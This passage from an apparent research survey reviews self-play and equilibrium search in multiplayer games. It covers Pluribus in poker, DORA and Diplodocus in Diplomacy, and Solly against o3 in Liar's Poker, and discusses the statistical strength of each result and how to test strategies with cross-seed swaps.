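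Pluribus learned by self-play with a sampled form of CFR, starting from random play and using no human games. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. The resulting rough plan for the whole game treated similar hands and similar bet sizes as the same. During a match, Pluribus searched for a better strategy for the current hand, but it did not adapt to individual opponents. The search let each remaining player continue with the original plan or with versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. This lowered the estimated value of strategies that work only if nobody departs from the original plan.

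In one experiment, five professionals at a time played 10,000 hands against one copy of Pluribus, which won 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the other, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, and Pluribus won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, added a third professional, Linus Loeliger, who lost 5 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 10.

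The format with five professionals and one copy of Pluribus measures how well Pluribus plays against people it did not train with. The format with one professional and five copies repeats the deviation test from the earlier section with a human as the responder, and no professional found a profitable deviation.

These figures include a correction for luck, which subtracts an estimate of how much lucky cards were worth without biasing the average. By Facebook AI's account, it cuts the number of hands needed about tenfold. Paterson and Sanders (2025), who built a rival poker bot, point out in *Playing the Player* that Pluribus lost money in the published hands before the correction. That loss is weak evidence against Pluribus, because the uncorrected standard error would be around 80 thousandths per hand, so a program that truly wins 48 thousandths per hand would still show a loss over 10,000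 hands about a quarter of the time. Even with the correction, the result against five professionals is a little under two standard errors from zero. The steady winnings over 12 days are a better sign, because the professionals could follow Pluribus by its alias from day to day and look for weaknesses.

### Diplomacy

Self-play did worse in the version of Diplomacy without negotiation. The seven players still have to cooperate, because an attack usually needs another unit's support, and a support order works only if it matches the attack exactly. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without human data. DORA looks one turn ahead, uses a no-regret method to find an approximate equilibrium for that turn, and trains its value network on the result, much like Nash-Q. Because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible moves, a population-style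 step adds promising new ones to the set it considers.

Seven players with equal results would score 14.3% each. SearchBot, in the table, is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA, run 1 | DORA, run 2 | 7.5% |
| DORA, run 2 | DORA, run 1 | 3.2% |
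| DORA started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DORA started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

The two runs of DORA differ only in their random seed, yet each does badly among copies of the other. This is the majority game on a larger scale. Each group has its own conventions, and a lone outsider follows the wrong ones. (The version started from human play also differed in a few training details.)

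The table doesn't show that any of these groups was close to equilibrium, since an outsider that scores badly may just be bad at exploiting the group. A policy can do very well against strangers and still be highly exploitable. In the two-player version of the game, DORA scored 78% against top human players, but a program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of the time.

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, steered training towards human conventions. In their agent, Diplodocus, each simulated player maximises

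uᵢ(π) − λ·KL(πᵢ, τᵢ)

where τᵢ is a policy that imitates human play. This is the pull towards a reference policy from regularised self-play, with human behaviour as the reference. Each simulated player draws its own λ, so the training population ranges from players who stick closely to human habits to players who mostly pursue reward. The agent itself plays with a small λ.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one program and six humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, with standard errors of 4 points, and ranked first and third by rating among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. An agent trained as a best response to imitated human play averaged 23%, too close to Diplodocus to tell which was stronger. The difference was clear in games against a mix of other programs, where Diplodocus averaged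 28% to 29% and the best-response agent averaged 18%.

### What 2025 and 2026 have added

The most relevant new experiment is *Beyond Reasoning*, in which a program called Solly plays three-player Liar's Poker. Players hold private digits and bid on how often a digit occurs across all hands, until everyone else challenges. The researchers chose this game because all three players stay involved, while most hold'em hands come down to two players after the first round of betting. Solly learned with R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego program, which has no convergence guarantee for three players. Over 100 hands against two former Wall Street experts, it won 0.17 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.15. The paper calls this elite human play, but the result could easily be luck. At the same average, its win rate would be two standard errors above zero after about 300 hands.

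Solly also played against two copies of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and lost 3 units per 100 hands. One copy of o3 won 15 and the other lost 12. Both copies bid according to their cards and assumed other players did the same, so the copy that bid straight after the other could work out part of the other's hand. Two players with the same habits can hurt a third without any agreement between them, so Ge and colleagues' results depend on who the opponents are.

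Other recent work does less to fill the gap. The *GTO Wizard Benchmark (2026)*, which lets AI agents play hold'em against a program trained by self-play, covers only two players. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal (2025)* evaluates agents for three to six players by comparing their choices with a hand-made reference strategy, so a high score shows agreement with that strategy. *Do LLMs Beat Nash? (2026)* tests whether language models can coordinate in a single round without communicating, but always pairs a model with a copy of itself. Copies may agree because the same option is salient to both, and it may not be salient to a different model. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment (2026)*, which studies self-play for training language models on human preferences, notes that no-regret learners still have no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium in its games with more than two players.

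### Two readings of the record

Equilibrium search arguably works well beyond what its theory guarantees. Pluribus beat professionals without a theoretical guarantee that it would, using a fixed strategy and a modest amount of computing. In three-player Leduc poker, strategies from separate runs came close to equilibrium and worked well when played together.

Poker may be an unusually easy case. Facebook AI acknowledges that poker players have little opportunity to communicate or collude, and that self-play can fail in very simple coordination games. If most hands quickly reduce to two players, much of the game is nearly two-player and zero-sum, the setting where the theory holds. Diplomacy lacks both features, and self-play from scratch in that game produced groups of agents that could not play with one another.

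The sceptic's reading explains more of the evidence because it accounts for Diplomacy as well as poker. It also fits MacQueen and Wright's measurements, which were low in Leduc poker and high in toy Hanabi. But the evidence for it comes from only a handful of games, and none of them has players with different roles and aims, such as firms and households.

A researcher can test whether strategies for a new game hold up by training several times with different seeds and then moving one player's policy from one run into another. In a game with types, this means a separate swap for each type, and the drop in the moved player's payoff is a lower bound on its vulnerability. The test should also include opponents trained by other methods, or people if possible, because results can vary greatly with the opponents. DORA scored 13% among humans, close to an equal share, but at most 7.5% among copies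 from another run of its own training.
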